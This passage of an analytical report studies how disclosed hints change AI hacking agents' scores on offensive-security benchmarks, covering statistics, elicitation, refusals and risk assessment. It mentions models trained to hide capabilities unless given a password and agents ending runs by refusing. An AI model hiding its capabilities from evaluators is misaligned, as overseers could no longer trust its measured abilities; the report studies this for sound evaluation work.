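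The guide also made the work quicker. Agents sent an average of 23 requests per run with it, compared with 56 when they had only the catalogue.

The first two totals are close, but they mostly come from different tasks. Only three of the 12 successes with the catalogue alone were repeated with the advice, and the other 11 successes with the advice were new. With the advice, agents solved more of the easiest versions (12 of 30 instead of 5) but fewer of the two harder ones (2 of 60 instead of 7). The advice may have helped with simple conditions and distracted agents from complicated ones. But each model tried each task only once with each prompt, so it isn't clear how many of these changes would have happened if it had repeated the task with the same prompt.

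### A test across ten services

The 30 tasks aren't independent, because the three versions of a service contain the same flaw. Wan therefore also compares the prompts service by service with a sign test. For each model, this test counts the services where the model solved more tasks with one prompt than with the other, and ignores ties. If the choice of prompt made no difference, the model would be equally likely to do better with either prompt on each of these services.

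GLM-5.3 did better with the guide than with the catalogue alone on all ten services. If the guide made no difference, this would be like ten coin tosses all landing the same way, which has a probability of 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Grok-4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each did better with the guide on nine services and tied on one. Leaving out the tie, the same calculation gives about 0.4% for each model. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the guide's effect.

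With the general advice, GLM-5.3 did better on three services and worse on two, Grok-4.7 did better on one and worse on one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on two and worse on one. Chance could easily produce these results, but that doesn't prove the advice was useless. So few services changed that the test could hardly have detected a benefit. Even if GLM-5.3 had improved on all five of the services that changed, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold, because five changes all go the same way by chance 6% of the time. The advice may have a modest benefit, though clearly a much smaller one than the guide's.

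All ten services also run on the same software, so one guide applies to all of them. The result is strong evidence about this workflow, but it doesn't show how much a guide would help with a different workflow.

### How much of the solution is in the guide?

The guide leaves out the secret values and the flaw in each service, but it contains almost the whole workflow, which was the hard part. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved seven of nine tasks when they had no workflow, and none of them when they had the full workflow. An agent with the guide therefore has mostly the easier part left to do. Wan treats the guided score as measuring success under a known protocol, not exploitation skill alone.

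No prompt in the experiment falls between the vague advice and the nearly complete guide, so the results don't show which parts of the guide mattered. In an earlier pilot, though, the catalogue lacked some of the field names, and GLM-5.3 solved none of 12 tasks without further help. After Wan added the names, the model solved four of the same 12. The comparison has only one run per task, but it suggests that a few specific facts can help more than general advice.

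A larger budget probably wouldn't have replaced the guide. Wan gave GLM-5.3 and Grok-4.7 up to 500 responses on each of nine tasks with the full workflow, and each model solved only one. In all 16 failed runs, the agent chose to stop before reaching the limit. But these runs used the earlier catalogue, so agents might do somewhat better with the field names added later.

The tasks are also artificial. Wan added the workflows to make the flaws harder to reach, and three of the ten services are simplified models of the systems they represent. After checking the code, Wan withdrew seven of the benchmark's 88 original services because they didn't carry out the claimed attack properly or had other faults. None of the seven is among the ten used here.

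### One missing name

The second experiment involved a single piece of information. The target is a service that accepts jobs and passes them to a background worker. To run a job, the agent has to name one of the worker's installed modules. The service's directory lists two harmless modules but not the privileged one the agent needs.

All 18 attempts by the same three models failed. In every attempt, the agent logged in, read the directory, submitted jobs and collected the results. The agents tried 67 different names for the missing module, and none was right. Wan then added the list of installed modules to the directory and changed nothing else. All 18 new attempts succeeded, and none took more than six responses.

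Unlike most hints, this one appeared in the target's output instead of the prompt, so agents still had to log in and read the directory to get it. They had already been doing that, and lacked only the name, which they had no practical way to work out.

Wan chose this target after seeing that no agent could solve it, so the jump from 0% to 100% isn't a typical effect of a hint. But the jump does explain why the general advice achieved so little. The advice directed agents to a part of the catalogue they could already read, but they needed a fact they couldn't discover, which the module list supplied.

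### When more information lowered the score

In AgentCyberRange's web tests, some scores fell after Liu and colleagues added the vulnerability types to the list of endpoints. Qwen-3.7-Max's single-attempt rate fell the most, from 26.36% to 12.73%, but its three-run average fell only from 21.52% to 20.00%, and its any-of-three rate rose. GPT-5.5's any-of-three rate fell from 47.27% to 43.64%, while its three-run average rose slightly.

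The next table converts the percentages into numbers of flaws. Each entry is the change in the number exploited, out of 110, when agents received the types as well as the endpoints.

| Model | Single attempt | Three-run average | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −5 | +1.0 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +5 | +3.7 | +4 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | −15 | −1.7 | +9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +5 | 0.0 | −1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1 | +6.7 | +15 |
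| Kimi-2.6 | −4 | −2.3 | −1 |

Only Kimi-2.6 did worse on all three measures, and its losses were small. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved on all three. If the types had harmed Qwen-3.7-Max, its three-run average should also have fallen clearly.

Liu and colleagues don't say whether the single attempt is one of the three runs. If it is, Qwen-3.7-Max exploited 42 flaws in total across its other two runs with the endpoints, and 52 across its other two with the types. The apparent collapse would come from comparing an unusually good run with an unusually bad one. If it isn't, the collapse did not recur in three further runs.

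GPT-5.5's any-of-three rate can fall without the agent getting worse. When given the endpoints, the agent exploited 52 flaws in at least one of three runs, succeeding in an average of 2.0 runs per flaw. When given the types, it exploited 48, with an average of 2.3 runs per flaw. An agent that finds the same flaws every time gains little from extra attempts, so a hint that makes runs more alike can lower the any-of-three rate while the average success rate per run stays the same or rises.

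### How large is the sampling error?

A score based on 110 flaws would vary if the agent ran again or faced another similar set of flaws. For a success rate p measured on n independent flaws, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Qwen-3.7-Max's single-attempt rates of 26.36% and 12.73% have standard errors of 4.2 and 3.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between them is √(4.2² + 3.2²), or about 5.3 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 10.3 points. If the hint had no effect, the change would be smaller than this margin about 95% of the time.

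The network results have much wider margins because, judging from the published percentages, they cover only 41 targets, each worth 2.4 points. The table uses the same calculation for both tracks and gives all changes and margins in percentage points.

| Agent and information added | Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.7-Max, vulnerability types | Single attempt | −13.6 | ±10.3 |
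| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, vulnerability types | Any of three | +13.6 | ±12.6 |
| GPT-5.5, vulnerability types | Any of three | −3.6 | ±13.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, network topology | Any of three | −4.9 | ±16.3 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, network weaknesses | Any of three | −2.4 | ±18.9 |
| GPT-5.5, network weaknesses | Any of three | +24.4 | ±20.8 |

Most of the drops are well within their margins of error. The exception is the drop in Qwen-3.7-Max's single-attempt rate, since chance would produce a change that large only about 1% of the time. But it is the most extreme of many results. AgentCyberRange has 24 changes in the single-attempt rate, from six agents, two tracks and two additions of information per track. If no hint had any effect and the changes were independent, the chance of at least one being this unlikely would still be about one in five.

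In the table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained as many flaws on one measure as Qwen-3.7-Max lost on another, and both changes slightly exceed their margins. Anyone who takes the fall as evidence that types harm Qwen-3.7-Max should also take the gain as evidence that they help DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Flaws in the same application

These margins are too narrow if an agent's attempts on flaws in the same application tend to succeed or fail together, which statisticians call clustering. AgentCyberRange's 110 flaws belong to only 15 applications, and the four largest contain half of them. An agent attacks a whole application in one run, so if it fails to log in or wastes its steps, it can fail on several flaws at once. The 110 flaws then provide less information than 110 independent tests would.

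Under the standard formula, clustering multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flaws per application and ρ is the correlation between their results. The number of flaws varies by application, so m is an average that gives more weight to applications with more flaws, about 9.6. Liu and colleagues don't publish results for each flaw, so the correlation is unknown. But even a low correlation of 0.1 would widen Qwen-3.7-Max's margin of error from 10.3 to 14.1 points, more than the 13.6-point fall.

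Clustering is probably stronger in the network tests, where an agent that fails to take over a pivot host can't reach any of the targets behind it. With the same correlation of 0.1, GPT-5.5's margin for the list of weaknesses would grow from 20.8 to about 25 points, slightly more than its gain of 24.4. The evidence that the list helps therefore depends on all six agents' three-run averages improving, not on any single agent's score.

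### Comparing the same flaws at both levels

The results at the two disclosure levels come from the same set of flaws, but the calculation so far treats them as if they came from different sets. Evaluators can be more precise by comparing the two results for each flaw. Only flaws that the agent exploits at one level but not the other provide evidence about the hint's effect.

GPT-5.5 exploited 52 flaws with the endpoints and 48 with the types. Suppose that 40 flaws were in both groups, so that it exploited 12 only with the endpoints and eight only with the types. Accounting for this overlap would shrink the 95% margin from 13.2 points to 7.9, still ignoring clustering. A larger overlap would narrow the margin further.

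The published results don't show how many of the 48 flaws were also among the original 52, but the fall could easily be chance whatever the overlap. The evidence for a fall would be strongest if all 48 were among the 52. Even then, only four results would have changed, all for the worse, and four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

Comparing results on the same flaws controls for differences in difficulty, but not for luck in individual runs. A matched comparison of Qwen-3.7-Max's single-attempt results would probably make the fall in its score look more convincing, even though the three-run results contradict it. Evaluators therefore need both matched tasks and repeated runs.

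### Explanations other than chance

An agent may concentrate on the flaw it has been told about and ignore easier ones. CVE-Bench and ExploitGym provide some evidence of this. One agent in CVE-Bench did better without a description of the flaw because it sometimes found an easier one, and some agents in ExploitGym gave up after deciding that the disclosed flaw was unusable.

This explanation fits AgentCyberRange less well, because its verifier gives no credit for easier flaws outside the list. Knowing a flaw's type could still hurt an agent that tried only the most familiar attack of that type and then moved on. Liu and colleagues don't compare the agents' behaviour across disclosure levels, so there is no direct evidence that this happened.

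**An agent with many leads may give each of them too few steps.** That could limit how much the endpoint list helps, particularly in large applications. But it can't explain why adding the types would lower the score, because the list still contains the same flaws, with one extra line for each. Evaluators could check how agents divide their effort by counting the steps spent on each endpoint, but Liu and colleagues don't publish these counts.

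**Early stopping.** A hint could make an agent stop early because it thinks it has finished or that the remaining targets are hopeless. The web tests show little sign of this. Qwen-3.7-Max's runs averaged 31 minutes with the endpoints and 36 with the types, and GPT-5.5's also became slightly longer.

A more suspicious case comes from the network tests, where Claude Opus 4.7's runs were shorter and less successful when it was given the topology. Liu and colleagues report that its average usage was 40.0 million (presumably tokens) without hints, 20.5 million with the topology and 41.1 million with the weaknesses. The figures don't show whether the shorter runs ended because the agent gave up, refused to continue or was interrupted by a technical problem.

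**Refusals.** *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a model refuses an attack can depend on how real or authorised the target appears, and that refusal rates vary widely between models. A hint changes the wording of the prompt as well as the agent's knowledge, so it could also change how often the agent refuses. The difference in score would then partly reflect the agent's willingness to attack rather than the value of the information.

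In Wan's results, the full guide raised Grok-4.7's score partly by getting the agent to send requests in more of its runs. The agent ended 13 of 30 runs without sending any requests when it had only the catalogue, 13 of 30 when it had the general advice, and 7 of 30 when it had the full guide. Among the runs in which it sent at least one request, it solved 5 of 17 with only the catalogue, 5 of 17 with the general advice, and 23 of 23 with the full guide.

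These early endings may not all be refusals, because the logs use the same label for a refusal and for any other run the model ends itself. Grok-4.7 did explicitly refuse one task on safety grounds in the 500-response test. But in 42 runs on a different set of targets, with other instructions and tools, it never stopped before its first request. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro always sent at least one request with all three prompts, so refusals can't explain the guide's effect on them.

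Refusals may also have affected Claude Opus 4.7's results in AgentCyberRange's network tests. The 12 refusals that Liu and colleagues excluded could be half of the 24 runs at one disclosure level or a sixth of the 72 runs across all three. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the agent can do when it cooperates. But if the agent refused more often on some networks than on others, the remaining runs at one level might cover easier networks than those at another, which would distort the comparison. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting refusals for each network and disclosure level, and scores with and without refusals.

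## What does the gap between two levels say about true capability?

A score at one disclosure level is a lower bound on what an agent can do with that information. In AgentCyberRange's web tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 16.06% with only the address and 32.12% with the vulnerable endpoints. That 16-point gap was measured on one agent with one set of prompts, tools and budget limits. Both scores are consistent with a gap of anywhere from zero to 84 points at the model's full capability.

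### Minimums and ceilings

A model's best attainable rate is the success rate it would reach with the best possible prompts, tools and settings within a fixed budget. Apart from sampling error, every measured score is a lower bound on that rate at the same disclosure level.

Extra information can't reduce the best attainable rate, because an agent can ignore it. If a hint distracts the model, evaluators can have the scaffold delete the hint from the prompt, and the agent will do as well as it did without it. This works even if the hint is wrong. A score with only the address is therefore also a lower bound on what the agent can do with the endpoints:

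score with address only ≤ best rate with address only ≤ best rate with endpoints

Taking the higher of two scores is useful when a hint appears to lower the score. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.04% in the network tests without hints and 10.56% when given the network topology. Allowing for sampling error, it must be able to reach about 15% with the topology too. But the higher score will sometimes be due to luck, so evaluators should repeat the better run before relying on it.

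The argument holds only if the goal is the same at both levels. In BountyBench the goals differ, because only the agent with the full report has to exploit one particular flaw. That agent would fail if it exploited another flaw, so the score without information isn't a minimum for the score with the report. The verifier also has to be right. When agents on Argus obtained a flag through an ordinary purchase, their success was no evidence that they could exploit anything.

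The informed score is a ceiling on the uninformed rate only if elicitation at the informed level brought out everything the agent can do. An agent's best attainable rate is no higher when it has to find the vulnerable endpoint than when it is given the endpoint, but a measured score may fall well below the best rate. Suppose an agent scores 20% with the endpoints because its scaffold often cuts off long replies from the website. Without that fault, it might reach 50% with the endpoints and 30% with only the website's address. The repaired agent could then beat the original 20% without any hints.

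Evaluators can seldom know that a test has brought out a model's full capability. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out in 2024 that prompting techniques kept improving, which made it hard to tell whether a failure was meaningful or whether a better technique would overturn it. More runs don't solve this problem. If an agent fails 30 independent attempts at a task, its success rate with that setup is probably below 10%, but that limit doesn't apply to the same model with a different scaffold.

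Under these rules, the gap between GPT-5.5's best rates could be anywhere from zero to 84 points. Its best rate must be at least 16% with the address and at least 32% with the endpoints. If better search tools let it find every flaw it can exploit, the two rates would be equal. If a better scaffold let it exploit every listed flaw but didn't improve its exploration, the rates would be 100% with the endpoints and 16% with the address.

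A hint may also raise a score without giving the agent anything it lacked. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. Such a model has the same ability with or without the password. Naming SQL injection could have a similar but milder effect if it prompts an agent to try an attack it already knew and had time to test. The gap would then come from poor elicitation at the lower level, not from missing facts.

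### Estimating how often the agent finds the flaw

The gap is more informative with a few added assumptions. Let D be the chance that an agent with only the address reaches a vulnerable endpoint, and let E be its chance of exploiting the flaw once it gets there. Then:

success with address only = D × E

An agent with the endpoint list doesn't have to search, so D is 1 and its score is an estimate of E. Dividing one score by the other gives the implied discovery rate:

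D = score with address only ÷ score with endpoints

This ratio is 0.50 for GPT-5.5 (16.06/32.12) and 0.25 for Kimi-2.6 (3.03/12.12). On this reading, GPT-5.5 reached half of the flaws it could have exploited and Kimi-2.6 reached a quarter. The table gives the ratio for all six agents on each measure that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | Three-run average | Single attempt | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
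| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The ratios for single attempts vary widely because they rest on few successes. GLM-5.1's 0.93, for example, is 13 flaws divided by 14. The three-run averages are steadier but still uncertain. Even if all 330 attempts per level were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.37 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5 and 0.13 to 0.49 for Kimi-2.6. These ranges overlap, so we can't firmly conclude that GPT-5.5 explores better than Kimi-2.6.

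The same calculation gives impossible probabilities in the network tests. Dividing each agent's three-run average without hints by its average with the topology gives 1.42 for Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly more than 1 for three others. A probability can't exceed 1, so these ratios contain noise or effects that the formula leaves out.

### What the ratio leaves out

One assumption is that the flaws an agent finds by itself are no easier to exploit than the others. For example, an application might have 100 flaws, half near the start page and half deep inside. With the endpoints, an agent exploits 50% of the shallow flaws and 10% of the deep ones, for a score of 30%. Without the endpoints, it reaches 60% of the shallow flaws and 20% of the deep ones. At the same exploit rates, it exploits 15 shallow flaws and one deep one, for a score of 16%. The ratio of the two scores is 16/30, or 0.53, but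 the agent reached only 40 of the 100 flaws.

The ratio of the two scores gives more weight to flaws that the agent is good at exploiting. If d is the chance of finding a particular flaw and e the chance of exploiting it, the ratio equals the average of d × e divided by the average of e. When flaws that are easy to find are also easy to exploit, the ratio overstates the agent's average chance of finding a flaw.

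The endpoint list also saves steps, which pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose an agent without the list reaches 70% of the flaws but, with fewer steps left, exploits only 23% of those, compared with 32% when it starts with the list. It would score 16%, and the ratio would again be about 0.50, even though the agent had found 70% of the flaws. The saving could be large in AgentCyberRange. Liu and colleagues sorted the agents' commands by purpose and found that most agents split their actions about evenly between exploration and exploitation.

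An agent without the list doesn't know that a page is vulnerable, so it may also reach the right endpoint, try one attack and leave. The formula counts this as a failure to discover the flaw, even though the agent found the page but didn't recognise its importance.

The April 2024 study of one-day vulnerabilities by Fang and colleagues can be used to check this formula. Their agent exploited 13 flaws with the description and one without it. Dividing the second number by the first gives an implied discovery rate of 8%. Without the description, the agent identified five of the 15 flaws, or 33%, so the formula understated discovery by a factor of four. The exact factor means little with so few flaws, but an underestimate is to be expected if a description helps the agent exploit flaws as well as find them.

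### A wider test of multiplying stages

Multiplying the success rates of successive stages is an established way to estimate how often an agent completes a task it rarely finishes. If an agent completes each of two stages 10% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. A hundred full runs would produce one success on average, too few for a good estimate, while a hundred tests of each stage would produce about ten successes per stage.

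Phuong and colleagues used this approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), calling the stages milestones. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested it in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) on ten tasks that involved programming, logic and mathematics. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and also tested each milestone 100 times. For every milestone after the first, each attempt started from a run that had completed the previous milestone.

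When success required every milestone in the right order, the product of the stages' success rates matched the true rate, within its margin of error, on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the margin on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. In one task, which involved a chain of puzzles stored in different folders, the milestones implied a success rate of 39%, but the agent gave the right final answer in 79% of full runs. Agents can skip a milestone, complete the milestones in another order or find a route that the evaluators didn't foresee.

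The endpoint formula is a milestone estimate with two stages. It suits AgentCyberRange fairly well in one respect, because the verifier accepts only attacks on listed endpoints, so an agent can't succeed without reaching one. On Argus, any route to the flag counts, so the same calculation would miss every success by an unplanned route.

Højmark and colleagues' method also avoids the problem of shallow and deep flaws, because they started the later stage only from points an agent had reached. Evaluators could do the same in a web application by saving its state whenever an agent reaches a vulnerable endpoint and starting new runs from there. Counting how often agents reach each endpoint would be a simpler check. AgentCyberRange's software saves every model response and tool call, so Liu and colleagues could make this count, but they don't publish one.

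### One attempt with the endpoints or three without?

An attacker without the endpoint list can run the agent again. The next table compares the help from the list with the help from repeated runs, counting how many of the 110 flaws each agent exploited. The last column is the mean per attempt across three runs, which depends less on luck than the result of a single attempt.

| Model | Any of three attempts, address only | Single attempt, with endpoints | Mean attempt, with endpoints |
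|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 40 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29 | 27 | 22.7 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 23 | 29 | 23.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17 | 14 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 14 | 16.0 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 9 | 14 | 13.3 |
| Mean | 21.5 | 23.0 | 21.2 |

GPT-5.5 scored higher with one informed attempt (36.36%) than with three uninformed ones (28.18%), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower (12.73% against 18.18%). Either difference could be due to chance. Of the six agents, three did better with one informed attempt and three with three uninformed ones. On average, the list raised scores about as much as two extra attempts.

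Extra attempts help most when an agent's failures are due to chance. If GPT-5.5 had the same 16.06% chance of exploiting every flaw, three attempts would yield 1 − (1 − 0.1606)³, or 41%, which is about 45 flaws. It exploited only 31, because it succeeded repeatedly on some flaws and never on others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro exploited 20, which is closer to the 25 expected with equal chances. Its successes were more scattered, so repetition helped it relatively more. If an agent misses an endpoint on every attempt, a list of endpoints will help it more than repetition.

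Three uninformed runs by GPT-5.5 also used more tokens, an average of 44.5 million per application (assuming that the published usage figures count tokens), compared with 13.8 million for one run with the endpoints. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 38.9 million and 11.2 million. For roughly the same number of tokens, both agents did better with the list of endpoints than without it. An average run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro exploited 16 flaws with the list and 9 without it.

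METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, reviews capability metrics that treat an agent's score as a function of the resources it uses, such as money, tokens or time. Evaluators could plot this function as a separate curve for each disclosure level. The vertical distance between two curves would show how much the extra information raises the score when resources are equal. The horizontal distance would show how many more resources the agent needs to reach the same score without that information. If the curve for the lower disclosure level flattens out below the other, no amount of resources within the tested range makes up for the missing information.

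Evaluators can use one set of runs to plot the chance of at least one success against the number of attempts. If c of n runs succeed, they can estimate the chance that a random selection of k runs includes a success as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. With two successes in 12 runs, for example, the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 120/220, or about 45%.

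*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to three sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Scores rose as attempts increased from 1 to 10 and the agent's rounds of interaction increased from 10 to 30, but each increase added less than the one before.

An attacker can use extra attempts only if they can tell whether each one worked and the target is in the same state for the next. Success is usually obvious in hacking because it returns protected data or grants access. The target's state is less dependable. An attacker can analyse a downloaded program as often as they like, but a live website may lock accounts or block the attacker's address after a few failures. A score that counts success in any of three attempts on freshly reset targets therefore overstates what repetition would achieve against a live system that reacts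 to failed attacks. The overstatement is smaller if the attacker can install a copy of the software and practise on it.

### Counting help in bits

Evaluators have also tried to measure how much help an agent receives. Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N for tasks that an agent couldn't complete even in stages. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, the model writes several possible next messages at each step. The evaluators sort them from most to least probable according to the model, and a human expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert goes, the more help the agent has received.

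If the expert picks message number i, the help counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The first message counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the third as about 3.6. The evaluators estimate the chance of success without help as 2 to the power of minus the total number of bits, which equals the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all steps.

Suppose an agent attacking the hypothetical web shop needs to make three good decisions: open the order search, test the keyword field and adapt the attack to the shop's database. The expert accepts the agent's first suggestion for the search, its third for the keyword field and its first for the database. The help adds up to 1 + 3.6 + 1, or about 5.6 bits, and the agent's estimated chance of success without help is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

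The method's main flaw is that it counts one bit of help even when the expert accepts the first suggestion. If nearly everything the model might write would make progress, the expert adds nothing, but the formula still halves the chance of success. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on the same ten tasks, with 16 possible messages per step and three assisted runs per task. The table gives six of their results, with success judged by the final answer.

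| Task | True success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling of a number | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Analysis of food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Calculation of freon volumes | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Chain of puzzles in folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Three linked Collatz programs | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Editing and rerunning a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

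The expert method underestimated the success rate every time, and its estimates bore little relation to the true rates. The estimates were low because the method counts even trivial steps as difficult. The doubling task has eight such steps, and counting one bit for each gives an estimated success rate of 1/256, or 0.4%, though the agent almost always completed the task. The researchers left failed runs out of the averages, which can only have raised the estimates.

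A different conversion from bits to probability wouldn't fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting after finding a bug. Each step adds to the total number of bits but hardly changes the chance of success. Eventually the easy task has the same total as a hard one, so no formula can turn that total into the right probability for both. Phuong and colleagues designed the method for cases where success is rare, and Højmark and colleagues' tests, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, contained few of these. But the argument about trivial steps doesn't depend on the model.

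Bits can also measure a disclosed fact, though with a similar weakness. If a shop has 64 equally likely endpoints, naming the vulnerable one supplies log₂ 64, or 6 bits, but an agent that can quickly test all 64 barely needs the hint. In Wan's experiment, the name of the unlisted module was decisive because agents had no practical way to work it out. The value of a hint depends on how easily the agent could have found the fact itself, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

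### Can better prompts and tools replace disclosed information?

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) introduces a checklist for getting the most out of a model. It covers techniques such as prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds that guide repeated improvement, and groups of models that criticise one another. According to the institute, research has found gains from such techniques comparable to those from using 5 to 20 times as much computation in training.

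Apart from internet access, these techniques don't supply facts about a particular target, but they may help an agent discover them. In the second study by Fang and colleagues, the team of agents did this and closed more than half of the gap left by a missing description. The techniques may also improve exploitation at every disclosure level, which would raise the scores but leave the gap in place.

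Wei and colleagues excluded outside information from their experiments because it would make it harder to separate the model's contribution from the source's. They tested extra attempts, longer runs, and three ways for an agent to improve from its own experience. In one, the model reads its last failed run and adds advice to the prompt for the next attempt. In another, the researchers train the model further on its own successful solutions to practice tasks. In the third, the model rewrites its scaffold's workflow and tracks which versions do best on the practice tasks.

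The advice that a model writes after a failed run is the closest of these to a disclosed hint. If an agent reaches an unusual page too late in one run, it can start the next run there. The agent then gets the information from its own work instead of from the evaluators, but it needs an additional attempt.

Wei and colleagues raised the success rate on one set of tasks by more than 40% relative to the starting agent, using eight hours on one H100 (a high-end AI processor) or the equivalent. The result shows that an agent's score before such improvement can be far below what it can reach. It is weaker evidence about whether improvement can replace disclosure, because the test set had only 36 tasks from a competition for secondary-school students. Such tasks come with a description and starter files, so an agent has much less to discover in them than in WordPress.

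OpenAI researchers found less room for improvement in a different model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss as capable as possible at hacking, assuming an attacker might spend millions of dollars on computing. They mainly trained it on capture-the-flag tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They also briefly tried new scaffolds and training on example solutions, but these helped very little. Even after the training, the model did worse than o3.

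The two results are compatible. gpt-oss had already received extensive reinforcement learning before its release, so Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains. Wei and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an older coding model. How much elicitation can raise a score probably depends on how much of that work the developer has already done, so a correction measured on one model doesn't automatically apply to another.

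Tuning a prompt can also turn it into a hint. An evaluator who reads an agent's failed runs may add advice to check administration pages for unsafe file paths. If the tests include the altered WordPress function in AgentCyberRange, that advice reveals part of the answer. The score rises, and the gain looks like the result of better elicitation even though the evaluator has disclosed information. The UK AI Security Institute's checklist includes avoiding data leakage. Wei and colleagues guarded against it by developing their improvements on 54 tasks and testing them on the other 36.

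The evidence so far suggests that tools and extra attempts can make up for missing facts that an agent is able to discover, such as an endpoint's address or the type of a flaw, but not for facts that the target never reveals and the agent can't guess. General advice made little difference in Wan's experiment, and PentestGPT-V2 showed that a specialised scaffold may not help either.

Evaluators comparing two levels need to put equal effort into elicitation at each. If they fix the scaffold only after seeing failures in runs where the agent was given the endpoints, the score for those runs will rise and the gap will look larger than it should. METR (2024) recommends using the best-performing version of the model and scaffold, and checking that the model can follow instructions and use its tools properly. The best version may differ between levels. An agent given only the address may need a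 tool for finding hidden pages, which is of little use to an agent that already has the list of endpoints.

Records of the runs can show whether faults affected one level more than another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found refusals and faulty tool use among the problems. Developers can deal with refusals more directly by training the model to comply with unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues did this with a version of gpt-oss, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. Running a model like this at every level would keep differences in refusal from affecting the gap.

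Evaluators don't yet have an agreed procedure for this work. NAAIMES (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from an international network on AI measurement, applies many of its recommendations to agents but refers readers to other documents for scaffold design. Two teams that follow sound practice and give the same model the same hints could therefore use different scaffolds and measure different gaps.

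## Which disclosure level should a risk assessment use?

A risk assessment should use at least two disclosure levels, one high and one low, because they test different things. If an agent fails even with substantial help, it probably lacks the capability. If it succeeds without help, it could probably carry out the attack without a skilled operator. Failure without help, or success with it, is much harder to interpret. How much information to give depends on which attacker the assessment considers.

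### Matching the information to the attacker

The table pairs each of five kinds of attacker with the closest disclosure level and lists reasons a score at that level could be higher or lower than the attacker's real success rate.

| Attacker | Closest level | Why the score may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans unknown websites | Address only | The agent knows that a flaw exists, and the site doesn't block it | The attacker can move on to weaker sites |
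| Works from published advisories | CVE description | The evaluators have already found an unpatched target | The attacker may also find the patch or an exploit online |
| Studies a patch | Patch and source code, often with a description | Some vendors release only compiled updates with little explanation | The attacker can choose the patch that looks easiest to exploit |
| Has inside knowledge | Login, source code or network map | Real networks may have defences that the test lacks | An insider may also know passwords and where the data are |
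| Guides the agent with expert hints | Location and type of the flaw | Evaluators know the answer, while an expert may guess wrong | An expert can correct the agent during the run |

A low score is least reassuring when the attacker scans many unknown sites. Suppose an agent breaks into 1% of sites when given only the address. That agent would be little use against a single target, but someone who ran it against 10,000 similar sites could expect to break into about 100. The cost per break-in matters more to this attacker than the success rate. But benchmark applications all contain flaws, so the rate on ordinary websites could be lower.

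The expert partner is the hardest to simulate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes vulnerability research with agents as usually directed by a human, who points the agent at a part of the software they know and steers it away from dead ends. Hints fixed at the start can't reproduce this guidance. Cybench's subtasks come closer because the agent receives them in stages, but their writers already knew the solution. A better test would give experts an unfamiliar target and compare their results with and without the agent.

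### What developers and institutes tell the agent

For its July 2026 system card on GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran CVE-Bench in the zero-day setting and withheld the source code. It used 34 of the 40 tasks and measured the average success rate over three attempts, but showed the score only in a chart. By September it had retired CVE-Bench because models' scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

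Three of the public benchmarks that OpenAI adopted for GPT-6 Astra give the agent more information about the flaw but a harder target or goal. ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro cover browsers' JavaScript engines. In November 2026, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes as a version of Astra trained for security work.

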